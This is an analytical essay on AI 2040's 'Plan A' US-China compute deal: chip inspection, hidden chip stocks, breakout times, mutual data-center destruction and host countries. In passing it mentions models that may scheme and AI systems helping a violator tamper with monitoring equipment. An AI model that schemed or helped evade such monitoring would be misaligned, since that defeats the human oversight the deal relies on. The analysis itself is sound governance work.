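The MIRI draft would nearly freeze AI development, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also puts chips under mutual inspection, but it lets both countries keep building data centers and training better models. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a year-by-year story and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

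Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the plan. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and some of the plan's text, gives his own opinions in it. He explains that in the story the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The deal therefore has to be "trustless," meaning that a country could safely sign it even if it expected the other country to break it at the first opportunity.

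### From chip factories to whitesites

Plan A would start with controls on new chips. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make them to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check that they comply. Alexander considers this the easy part, because it mostly tightens existing restrictions and lets China take part in the auditing.

The governments would then locate existing chips. Most are in data centers the size of small cities that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such sites, because company publications alone are not reliable enough. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead auditors to most of the remaining chips. The AI Futures Project estimates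 that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Finally, the owners would move their chips into "whitesites," licensed data centers that the other country's auditors may inspect. Equipment at each whitesite would monitor what the chips were doing, and the auditors would make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. New chips would go straight from the factory to a whitesite.

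### One ceiling for both countries

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models, but with a limit on what the models can do. Both governments would raise this limit at the same time and rate. In the story, they raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Those systems spend the next few years working on how to make more powerful ones safe.

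Frontier developers would also have to publish their model designs and training methods, though they could keep the trained models private. 80,000 Hours lists this transparency among the plan's principles, along with letting several companies in several countries reach comparable capability. A Chinese company that fell behind could catch up partly by reading what its American competitors published.

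The two countries would therefore have the same limits on what they may build and much of the same knowledge, but unequal chip stocks. The project assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the project expects the United States to have 84 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade and China almost 16 percent. Applied to 200 million H100e, those shares give the United States about 168 million and China about 32 million.

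With stocks that large, the example's training run of 1e28 FLOP would take the United States 41 hours and China nine days. If detection and response still took 60 days, the margins would be −58 and −51 days, nearly equal only because both countries could finish long before anyone stopped them. A nine-day response gave both countries a positive margin with the stocks of early 2026, but here it would come a week too late to stop the United States.

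Plan A therefore relies on inspectors to notice a violation and on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter it, rather than on a long breakout time at the declared sites. Each country could destroy the other's data centers if it accepted the loss of its own. This would involve placing data centers in countries such as Mongolia and Canada. If deterrence failed, the extra chips would make the race that followed much faster, which is the "dry tinder" problem that Forethought raises.

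A commenter in the project's online discussion pointed out that, if the deal collapsed after research had been shared, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build superintelligence, instead of one or two American companies. Sharing research would leave China less exposed to an American breakout than it is today, but both countries would have more potential violators to watch.

Equal rules might not keep the two economies level either. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year with the help of AI while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's. The plan would confine the fastest AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

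### The chips that nobody finds

Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in whitesites, and that China could be similarly confident about American chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is a share of each country's own chips, not of the world's total. In the online discussion, the AI Futures Project assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, which is close to 1.5 percent of China's 32 million (480,000) but only 0.25 percent of the world's 200 million.

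The same percentage of American chips would be about 2.5 million H100e, so a rule that treats both countries alike would leave China facing a possible secret project five times as large as the one the United States faces. To reduce the hidden American stock to 500,000 H100e, auditors would have to find 99.7 percent of American chips. China would have good reason to demand this, and it may be feasible because American companies' public records are better than Chinese companies'.

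The world total of 200 million is plausible. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. The 2025 prediction was a little below the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's later figures imply. China's share is less certain. If it stayed near the 5 percent that Epoch AI found for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of China's chips in 2029 would be 150,000 H100e.

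Smuggled chips make the 98.5 percent estimate harder to accept. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was more than a third of China's stock at the end of 2025. If auditors found none of those chips, only about 2 percent of a stock of 32 million would go undetected, or 5 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Smuggling after 2025 would add to both figures. The 98.5 percent estimate therefore depends on auditors finding many of the smuggled chips, or on China's stock growing so much that their share is negligible.

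Unlike a build-down, that growth makes hidden chips a smaller advantage over the other country. In the earlier example, 500,000 hidden chips more than tripled a country's stock after it was cut to 200,000 H100e. Added to a stock of 32 million, they increase it by less than 2 percent. But the hidden chips can do just as much computing in either case, so growth doesn't make them any less able to train a dangerous model.

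### Why a hidden project might need more than a decade

Alexander reports the project's estimate that a country using its hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A commenter inferred from the scenario's figures that a covert project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044.

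The decade allows for research and for more computing than the example's training run, which 500,000 H100e could finish in 579 days. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* noted that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used 4e28 FLOP to create Agent-5, a superintelligent system. The hidden chips would need a little over six years to do that much computing. The rest of the decade would go to research, because nobody would yet know how to build such a system and the project would have to run many experiments to find out.

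In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The commenter who worked out these dates asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for what looked like one year's work. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives most of the progress and that a covert project would have far less compute than an ordinary one.

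The project's own model is more detailed, but a rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on better algorithms. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be working on AI research. If those 100 million chips needed one more year to reach superintelligence, 500,000 chips would need 200 years. But algorithms would improve in the meantime. If they became k times as efficient every year, the hidden project would finish after t years, where:

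(k^t − 1) ÷ ln k = years of work at today's efficiency

The table compares the hidden stock that matches the project's figure for China with 1.5 percent of the American stock.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years needed with 500,000 H100e | Years needed with 2.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 |
| 1.3 times (a quarter of the historical pace) | 15 | 9 |
| 1.7 times (half the historical pace) | 8.6 | 5.7 |
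| 3 times (the historical pace) | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The calculation omits some factors that would help a hidden project. For instance, competing companies repeat much of each other's work, so a newcomer might not need to do all of it. The calculation also omits factors that would slow the project, such as worn-out chips and a shortage of researchers. Still, a delay of more than a decade requires algorithms to improve much more slowly than they have in the past. With the larger American stock, even a quarter of the historical pace is slightly too fast.

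The estimate also assumes that the covert project can't get more chips. This is more plausible than the assumption about algorithms, because auditors would be watching a small number of factories. AI 2040 says governments would have their best chance to hide more chips at the start, before the chips were in whitesites.

### Publishing research while trying to slow it down

Plan A's transparency rule seems to work against its limit on hidden projects, because a covert team could read every published advance. The AI Futures Project recognizes this problem, which is one of the main reasons the plan tries to get most of its progress from additional chips. A hidden project benefits from a more efficient algorithm but not from another million chips in a whitesite.

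The project expects publication to slow research on algorithms, because companies will invest less in discoveries that competitors can copy immediately. A commenter objected that the first company to use an idea still has an advantage. Another said that freedom to publish attracts researchers. According to that commenter, one of the plan's authors found this point compelling on a podcast and conceded that it would mostly be up to regulators to slow the research.

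Regulators might not be able to do this. One skeptic imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking paper on training data, whose method turns out to make models smarter. By the time the small American regulator has contacted its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody starts a diplomatic fight over the details the Indian company left out. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more likely to scheme. The regulator takes another month to call the president, who is busy and would have to show other leaders that he was willing to go to war over an ambiguous result. The skeptic doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half. In the table, that would give a hidden project of 500,000 H100e less than nine years.

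A single breakthrough could shorten the time further. Another critic in the discussion expected researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic wanted governments to restrict AI research much as the United States restricted military radar technology, with security clearances and penalties for sharing discoveries. Chinese and American officials would also be present in each other's laboratories.

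The AI Futures Project said it was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant made the more basic objection to the critic's proposal that if both governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, either could run it secretly on hidden chips. Keeping the algorithm from everyone else would therefore not make their agreement more stable.

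*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reply to a similar objection: sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and there would need to be some reason to expect more of them under Plan A. This is a fair reply to the claim that a breakthrough is likely, but it is less reassuring for an agreement that has to last ten years and could fail after one bad surprise.

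Alexander agrees that algorithms and chips will eventually improve enough for someone to train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. Trustless agreements would then be impossible, since anyone could be hiding a few suitable machines. He proposes finishing the safety work within a decade or two, before that happens.

AI Futures Project also thinks that other governments would very probably discover a covert project of this size. By 2040 in the story, these governments are very confident that none exists, thanks to new technology such as reliable lie detectors. In the discussion, one author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI development paused at the level of top human experts. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and invites others to study the plan's feasibility.

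### Monitoring that is one or two years away

Moving chips into whitesites helps only if auditors can tell what the chips are doing. Alexander says the necessary technology would take one to two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organizations developing it. Other researchers estimated two to five years for strong security features built into chips, although whitesites could use separate monitoring devices first.

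The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to start this work before there is any agreement. It recommends that a consortium of government and industry build prototypes, shared hardware for testing them, and eventually one fully verifiable data center. Chinese and American engineers could then test that data center, and negotiators could base their timetable on the results.

If a deal came before the technology was ready, the two countries could switch chips off until it was. A commenter describes Plan A as beginning with a temporary full shutdown, which inspectors could verify with cameras and visits. But a shutdown of one or two years would be expensive for the owners, and the chips would still be in their racks, so a government that changed its mind could turn them back on.

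Even good monitoring would miss some activity, and the amount missed could grow with the number of chips. One commenter quotes the plan as seeking 99.99 percent confidence that auditors have verified 99.9 percent of the compute. With 200 million H100e, the unverified 0.1 percent would be 200,000, less than half of the project's estimate for a hidden stock. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, reports that the plan's rules for storing user data allow for as many as 100 billion H100e. At that size, 0.1 percent would be 100 million, so the 99.9 percent standard would have to become much stricter as the whitesites grew.

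The essay also objects that optical taps would give governments physical access to unencrypted data passing through the whitesites, at a time when people and businesses might depend on AI for almost everything. According to the essay, a guarantee that companies keep no record of users' requests would cover only 100,000 H100e worldwide. The project replied that the plan would still work reasonably well if the guarantee covered a much larger share of compute, and that governments would have even more opportunity for surveillance in an unrestricted race.

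Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the related charge that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon." Alexander points out that the tracking is meant to let both countries know where the chips are. Knowing a chip's location doesn't require reading its users' messages, but the essay's strongest complaint is about what governments could read once the chips were in whitesites.

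### Who decides what is allowed

The essay's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements about the rules. In the scenario's example, in 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. The method could be extremely valuable, but safety tests examine a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could acquire abilities nobody had tested. American regulators want to ban the method, while Chinese regulators see no problem with it.

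The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other by telephone. Xi Jinping eventually agrees to ban the method if the United States does the same. In the scenario, countries would generally ban training practices that most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

The essay argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes by a contest of strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure meant to produce different results from such a contest. Under Plan A, each country could cripple the other's economy by destroying its data centers, so governments would want to know what would happen before a quarrel went that far. A voting system might not satisfy them, because neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for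 Political Feasibility*, Friedman likewise asks who would set the capability limits and who would inspect sites linked to the military.

The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had made the right choice. They said they would welcome a better procedure. Even without one, they argued, research transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on today's race.

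The essay's author answered that the missing procedure could keep countries from joining. Joining would definitely give a rival the power to destroy their data centers, while the danger from a future AI is uncertain. A country might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than the American economy, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centers.

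Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage of a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. The only sign of a dangerous AI project might be disagreement among experts. In the continual-learning example, neither country is hiding anything and both have read the same research, so better monitoring would not help them decide whether the method is safe.

The two governments could prevent some of these crises by agreeing that the ceiling stays where it is until both approve a change, much as the MIRI draft's fixed limits would remain in force during a deadlock. This default would favor whichever country was more willing to wait. The governments would also need a way to decide whether a new method, such as continual learning, fell under the existing ceiling or required a new decision.

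## Hosting AI chips in third countries

The risk of carrying out the threat to destroy data centers under AI 2040 depends partly on where they are. Bombing a rival's territory could start a war, whereas seizing or shutting down its computers in a third country might not. Hosting chips abroad would be comparable to Iran sending most of its enriched uranium to Russia. So far, companies have placed AI chips abroad only for commercial reasons, such as cheap power and fast construction, not to slow a breakout.

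### American chips in the Gulf

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is one of the largest AI data centers under construction outside the United States. The state-backed Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the UAE president's website. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, starting with 200 megawatts, on a campus that could eventually reach 5 gigawatts.

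Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that the first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 250,000 H100e. The table applies the same ratio to the later stages. It adds the campus's chips to the American stock of 15.6 million H100e and to China's 1.8 million, and shows how long the example's training run of 1e28 FLOP would take.

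| Stage | Chips (H100e) | Run on these chips alone (days) | Run if added to the US stock (days) | Run if added to China's stock (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 250,000 | 1,157 | 18 | 141 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 1.25 million | 231 | 17 | 95 |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 6.25 million | 46 | 13 | 36 |

The full campus would shorten the American breakout time by only five or six days, but China's by 125. The United States therefore has much more reason to worry about Chinese access to the site than to value the extra capacity.

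In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, about a third of what Stargate UAE's first phase needs, so the project would need more licenses. Humain and the American company xAI also announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, which could hold about 625,000 H100e at the same ratio.

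These figures describe plans and permissions, so the number of chips running in late 2026 may be much lower. More than 5,000 people were working on the Abu Dhabi site in December 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Clears First Construction Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the developers still expected to open the first phase in the third quarter. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that part of the project had no confirmed completion date.

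President Trump announced the agreement with the UAE in May 2025, but a month later American officials had not decided what security conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The November approvals required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions, and the Commerce Department said it would monitor compliance. Cisco is supplying "zero-trust" security for Stargate UAE, which checks every user and device, including those already inside the network.

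The United States can also use intelligence to enforce its export controls. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis to its clients, says the White House wants enforcement officials to have better access to American intelligence. It also warns that the controls remain in place despite the administration's enthusiasm for exporting American AI.

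All of these checks are meant to help Washington detect whether chips, or access to them, have leaked to China. Beijing could not use them to find out whether OpenAI was using the site for a forbidden training run. A treaty that relied on Gulf data centers would have to give Chinese inspectors access too, or employ inspectors whom both countries trusted.

### Whose breakout capacity is it?

In a secret breakout, Stargate UAE would count as American, because OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In an open breakout, the United States could not be sure of keeping the chips. The UAE would have to choose between the United States, a longtime ally, and China, its largest trading partner, and it could cut the power. The Emirati government could also seize the chips. With the full campus, it could finish the example's run in 46 days, although it would need engineers and probably an existing frontier model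 to start from.

A baseline should count each chip once, but a cautious estimate of breakout times should count it toward the total of every government that could plausibly use it. The totals would add up to more than the world's stock of chips. That would be a nuisance in negotiations, but it is safer than letting each government attribute the hosted chips to another.

Chinese companies rent chips abroad on similar terms. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, describes a three-year contract worth over $1.2 billion that lets Tencent use 15,000 Nvidia B200s near Osaka. A Japanese company, Datasection, owns and runs them. They equal about 37,500 H100e, or 50 times the limit above which the November 2026 US rule requires a license.

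Before that rule, Washington could have restricted such rentals through the conditions on export licenses but chose not to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that it held back because renting to Chinese companies let American officials see some of what those companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services, and left Washington with something to restrict later. Whether Washington restricts rentals also affects breakout margins, because Japan could switch off the Osaka chips in an open breakout. If the new rule leads Tencent to buy Huawei chips for use at home instead, China may have less computing power overall but more that it can count on in a breakout.

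### How a shutdown abroad would lengthen a breakout

AI 2040 would make this kind of control mutual. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that data centers built after the deal should be easy for the rival to destroy, and described two ways to arrange that.

One option is to build American chips that stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips that need the same from the United States. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages.

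The other method is cruder but harder to hack. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each country's troops could seize the other's data centers. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the soldiers arrive. Either way, the violator would lose the chips without anyone having to fire missiles at Northern Virginia. He recommends using both methods, because some politicians distrust technical switches and others can't imagine putting American data centers in Mongolia.

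A violator that lost its chips abroad would have to finish the job with the ones at home:

breakout time = time until shutdown + (work remaining ÷ speed of the chips at home)

The table applies this to a country with 1 million H100e at home and the rest abroad, assuming that the violator can copy its half-trained model home before the shutdown.

| Total stock (H100e) | Breakout time with no shutdown (days) | With a shutdown after 1 day (days) | With a shutdown after 7 days (days) |
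|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29 | 280 | 226 |
| 100 million | 2.9 | 190 | 2.9 |
| 168 million | 1.7 | 122 | 1.7 |

A fast shutdown adds months even when the total stock is very large, but a shutdown after a week adds no time for the two larger stocks, because the run has already finished. The interval between "continue" messages matters for the same reason. If each message kept the chips running for a week, a country with 100 million H100e could finish the run on a single message.

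If the violator couldn't get its half-trained model out of the hosted data center, it would have to start again at home, which would take at least another 289 days. Guarding the data center's network connections could therefore help almost as much as being able to destroy the data center.

If the two methods were combined and Chinese troops captured American chips in Mongolia intact, China would hold both the chips and the codes that kept them running, and could use them for its own breakout. Requiring messages from both countries would reduce this risk, as long as Chinese engineers could not remove the lock from captured chips.

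### The "dry tinder" argument

AI 2040 needs a way to destroy chips because it would let countries build so many. Forethought compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds large wooden structures to study and guide it. If the fire gets in anyway, the structures make it spread much faster.

The extra speed would come from the two hundredfold increases in compute, by 2033 and 2040, that the plan allows while it holds back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

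speedup = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

By 2033 there would have been two tenfold increases, for a 25-fold speedup, and by 2040 four, for a speedup of about 600-fold. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Published algorithms that governments had forbidden would add to the danger, because a country that left the deal could adopt them all immediately. More companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion.

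Forethought concludes that the pause becomes less stable, because a secret project might gain a decisive advantage within a week, and anyone who feared such a project would be tempted to move first. It also concludes that if the deal collapses, the race that follows is more dangerous than it would have been without a deal.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times as fast could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

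The most extreme speedups are doubtful. A reader of Forethought's post pointed out that some steps in research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, more chips can't produce them sooner. Squeezing a year of progress into a day would require a way around nearly every such delay. Another reader doubted that current AI methods were close to an explosion, but worried that the AI industry is paying for a huge stock of chips that some later discovery could suddenly make dangerous.

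Even the two-week figure for 2033 would be too fast for most of the responses considered so far. According to Friedman, the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Would a government use the switch?

The AI Futures Project proposes hosting new chips abroad to address dry tinder, because this makes the buildup reversible. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the chips they had added since signing it and return to roughly their starting positions. Forethought accepts this reasoning but doubts that hosting abroad would work in practice.

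Detection might take several days, which could be too long. A violator could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of AI systems as capable as human experts. It could also continuously send model weights and research home to keep its lead even if it lost the data centers. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, but the people who strengthen the equipment would also need to look for those weaknesses.

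Destroying the chips might also take too long. The violator could fly in troops to defend its data centers or disable the shutdown switches beforehand. Forethought therefore proposes banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centers. A third power would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe put some of its chips within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, neither could stop a European breakout by itself. The United States would have to trust China to do its share, and China and Europe could agree to break out together.

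Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy the data centers might choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. The same fear would work against the AI deal, because China might hesitate to destroy American data centers knowing that it would then lose its own. It would suffer an immediate and certain economic loss in response to a violation whose danger was still open to dispute.

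The loss would also go well beyond data centers. If chip factories and large numbers of robots survived, the violator could soon rebuild, so the plan puts factories and robots within the other side's reach too. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and that the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

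China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's working compute in 2040 and China 20 percent. Each country would also keep older chips in "cold storage," where the other side can't destroy them. The United States would hold 80 percent of those chips and China 8 percent. Destroying the working data centers would increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This would make the American threat more credible than the Chinese one and leave China more exposed to a breakout, even though the deal looked balanced while it lasted.

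Cold storage also limits how much safety destroying chips would add. If all 200 million H100e that the AI Futures Project expects the world to have at the start of 2029 were in storage, the United States would have 160 million and could finish the example's run in two days once the chips were working. China would have 16 million and need 18 days. If reinstalling the chips took 90 days, the breakout times would be about 92 and 108 days. With a 60-day response, the margins would be +32 and +48 days, almost entirely because the chips were in storage.

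Kokotajlo agrees that governments might not destroy the chips. In the example he gave 80,000 Hours, a new American president favors AI, safety research has gone well, and American companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely. Other countries are unsure but don't want to wreck their economies over something that will probably turn out fine, so the United States goes ahead. He still considers this much better than today's race, because everyone would have had years to examine the technology. He says other governments would destroy the chips if they were truly frightened.

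That last point assumes that governments would judge the danger correctly and quickly. The violator could finish during a few days of debate. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. This would avoid the delay, but there would be no people involved who might notice a false alarm.

As an alternative, Forethought prefers that countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. If the deal broke down, countries would have to build data centers before they could race at full speed. Governments could also change course more easily, since adding chips later is simpler than persuading people to destroy valuable ones. The drawback is that software leaks more readily to secret projects.

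Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers adding chips partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new methods are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to make AI systems unsafe. Extra chips would also let developers use safety techniques that make an AI system take ten times as much compute to run.

### Misuse and false alarms

A government might also destroy data centers over an unrelated quarrel, or on impulse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which Chinese leaders refuse to join because an unstable American president might do this. A quick and bloodless method of destruction is less likely to start a war, but for the same reasons it could make such attacks more likely.

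Kokotajlo answers that making a government lose its own data centers when it uses the mechanism is meant to prevent misuse. No government would accept that loss over a tariff, but it might do so to stop a rival from gaining complete power over it. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, also sees an advantage in mutual destruction, because a switch that stops computing for everyone concentrates less power than one that lets a few countries or companies cut off their enemies and exempt themselves.

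This protection works only if both sides would lose about equally. China might come to need its chips less than the United States does, but the cold-storage figures suggest the opposite risk: destroying the chips would restore a tenfold American lead in compute. That might appeal to an American president who cared more about relative power than about the economy.

Errors are also more likely because there is no warning signal as clear as a missile launch. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) criticizes a related proposal for the same reason. Under that proposal, countries would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Arnold thinks its supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe attempts at dominance.

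The AI Futures Project would have data centers publish logs of their research in real time, so that rival companies and foreign experts could spot a dangerous project almost at once. Monthly inspections would leave weeks in which to cheat, and a few auditors might mistake forbidden training for harmless safety research. Publication should make detection much faster as long as the logs are honest. It would help much less if experts could see a project but disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Kokotajlo says his team's biggest concern is that regulators might approve something unsafe, and that anyone who finds the risk unacceptable should favor a complete halt.

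### Choosing a host

Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if Canada is chosen because it is an easy target for the United States. The post responds that this is not an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. Kokotajlo says that if Canada refuses, negotiators can find a country that wants the role.

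He expects several countries to volunteer as hosts. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise have no say in how AI develops. In return for hosting, it could ask for money, part ownership of the data centers, and the right to see what they were doing. It would also gain the power to destroy the data centers, which he regards as a major concession by the countries that own the chips. Astral Codex Ten presents data centers mainly as a benefit offered to smaller countries for following the rules, and says these countries' participation isn't strictly necessary. But if a country hosted much of the world's compute, its participation would be necessary.

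Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. He also thinks exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first attack, whereas these data centers would be valuable and easy to capture. Each owner might therefore feel pressure to use its chips before losing them, and each rival might want to strike first.

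Hosts also differ in how quickly they could supply power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. It ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

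To host 100 million H100e at Stargate UAE's ratio of chips to power, Mongolia would need 80 gigawatts, as much as 16 campuses the size of the one planned in Abu Dhabi. If the Carnegie Endowment's estimate held for such a project, each year of delay would cost about $400 billion. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but the United States would still be relying on a country with little electricity to spare.

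A rival that controls a host country's electricity may not need troops to interfere with the chips there. The Baker Institute (2025) warns that companies linked to China may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies already rent chips.

| Host | Location and alliances | Power and construction | Who could seize the chips or cut them off |
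|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Far from both rivals; close to the United States but trades heavily with China | Among the fastest places to build | Mainly its own government |
| Canada | Borders the United States and belongs to NATO | Competitive | The United States, probably quickly |
| Mongolia | Between China and Russia; allied with neither China nor the United States | Would need vast new supplies | China, probably quickly |
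| Finland | Borders Russia and belongs to NATO | Competitive | Its own government; hard for China to reach |
| India | Borders China but has no military alliance with either rival | Competitive | Its own government; a large army could resist China |
| Southeast Asia | Close to China; alliances vary by country | Chinese-linked companies may influence some grids | Host governments, and possibly China through the power supply |

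A good commercial host for AI chips has nearly the opposite qualities of a good treaty host. OpenAI wants a host that can protect its chips from China. AI 2040 proposes putting American chips in a country that can't protect them from China, and Chinese chips in one that can't protect them from the United States. The UAE and Finland are better suited to commercial hosting, and Canada and Mongolia to treaty hosting.

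A distant host could still work if both rivals trusted it to cut the power when either broke the deal. The host would have to decide whether a violation had happened, and both rivals would try to influence its decision. Kokotajlo thinks it very plausible that negotiations would fail over which countries get the ability to destroy which data centers.

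## Data centers run jointly by rival states

Rivals that can't agree on who should be able to destroy which data centers could run some of them together. The chips would do nothing unless both sides agreed, whereas under inspection the owner decides what its chips do and the other side watches. To cheat, a government would have to get around its partner or throw it out, rather than deceive inspectors.

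Under joint control, each state would still need to inspect the other's computing jobs closely enough to understand what it was approving. Otherwise, one side could disguise forbidden training as medical research and get the other to approve it.

### Ways to share control

The simplest way to run a data center jointly is to share the staffing. American and Chinese engineers would work in the same control room, and either team could stop a job. This needs no new technology, but it works only while the host government lets the foreign staff stay.

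Divided keys would build the same rule into the hardware through licenses that expire unless renewed, much like the "continue" messages in AI 2040. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a licensing system that could split its secret key among several parties, so that none could issue a license alone. The chip would have to answer a new coded challenge before each renewal, so no one could stockpile licenses. A missing answer wouldn't prove tampering, because the chip might simply have failed.

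Governments could also give the chips to an international operator with its own staff. Harack and colleagues think countries could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because members of a shared institution usually see enough of its work to notice misuse. They point to the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries that mattered to its members' security. They consider pooling easier to verify than rules about what national data centers may compute.

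The most ambitious form is a single international project that replaces all the national ones. The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs. A group led by David Lilienthal, consulting for Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department, looked for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes their conclusion that a ban enforced only by inspection offered "no prospect for security against atomic warfare."

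The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all dangerous nuclear facilities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could carry out safer activities under license. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would simplify verification because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a clear violation, whatever its owner intended to do with it. A ban on nationally controlled AI data centers above a certain size would have the same advantage, since inspectors could identify a violation without knowing what the chips were computing.

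Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumes that a government could seize any nuclear plant on its territory, and admits that United Nations guards could be "little more than a token." It therefore proposes spreading the plants among several countries. If one country seized its plants, others could take over the ones on their own soil. They would also have time to prepare, because the first country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

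Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called this unrealistic. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

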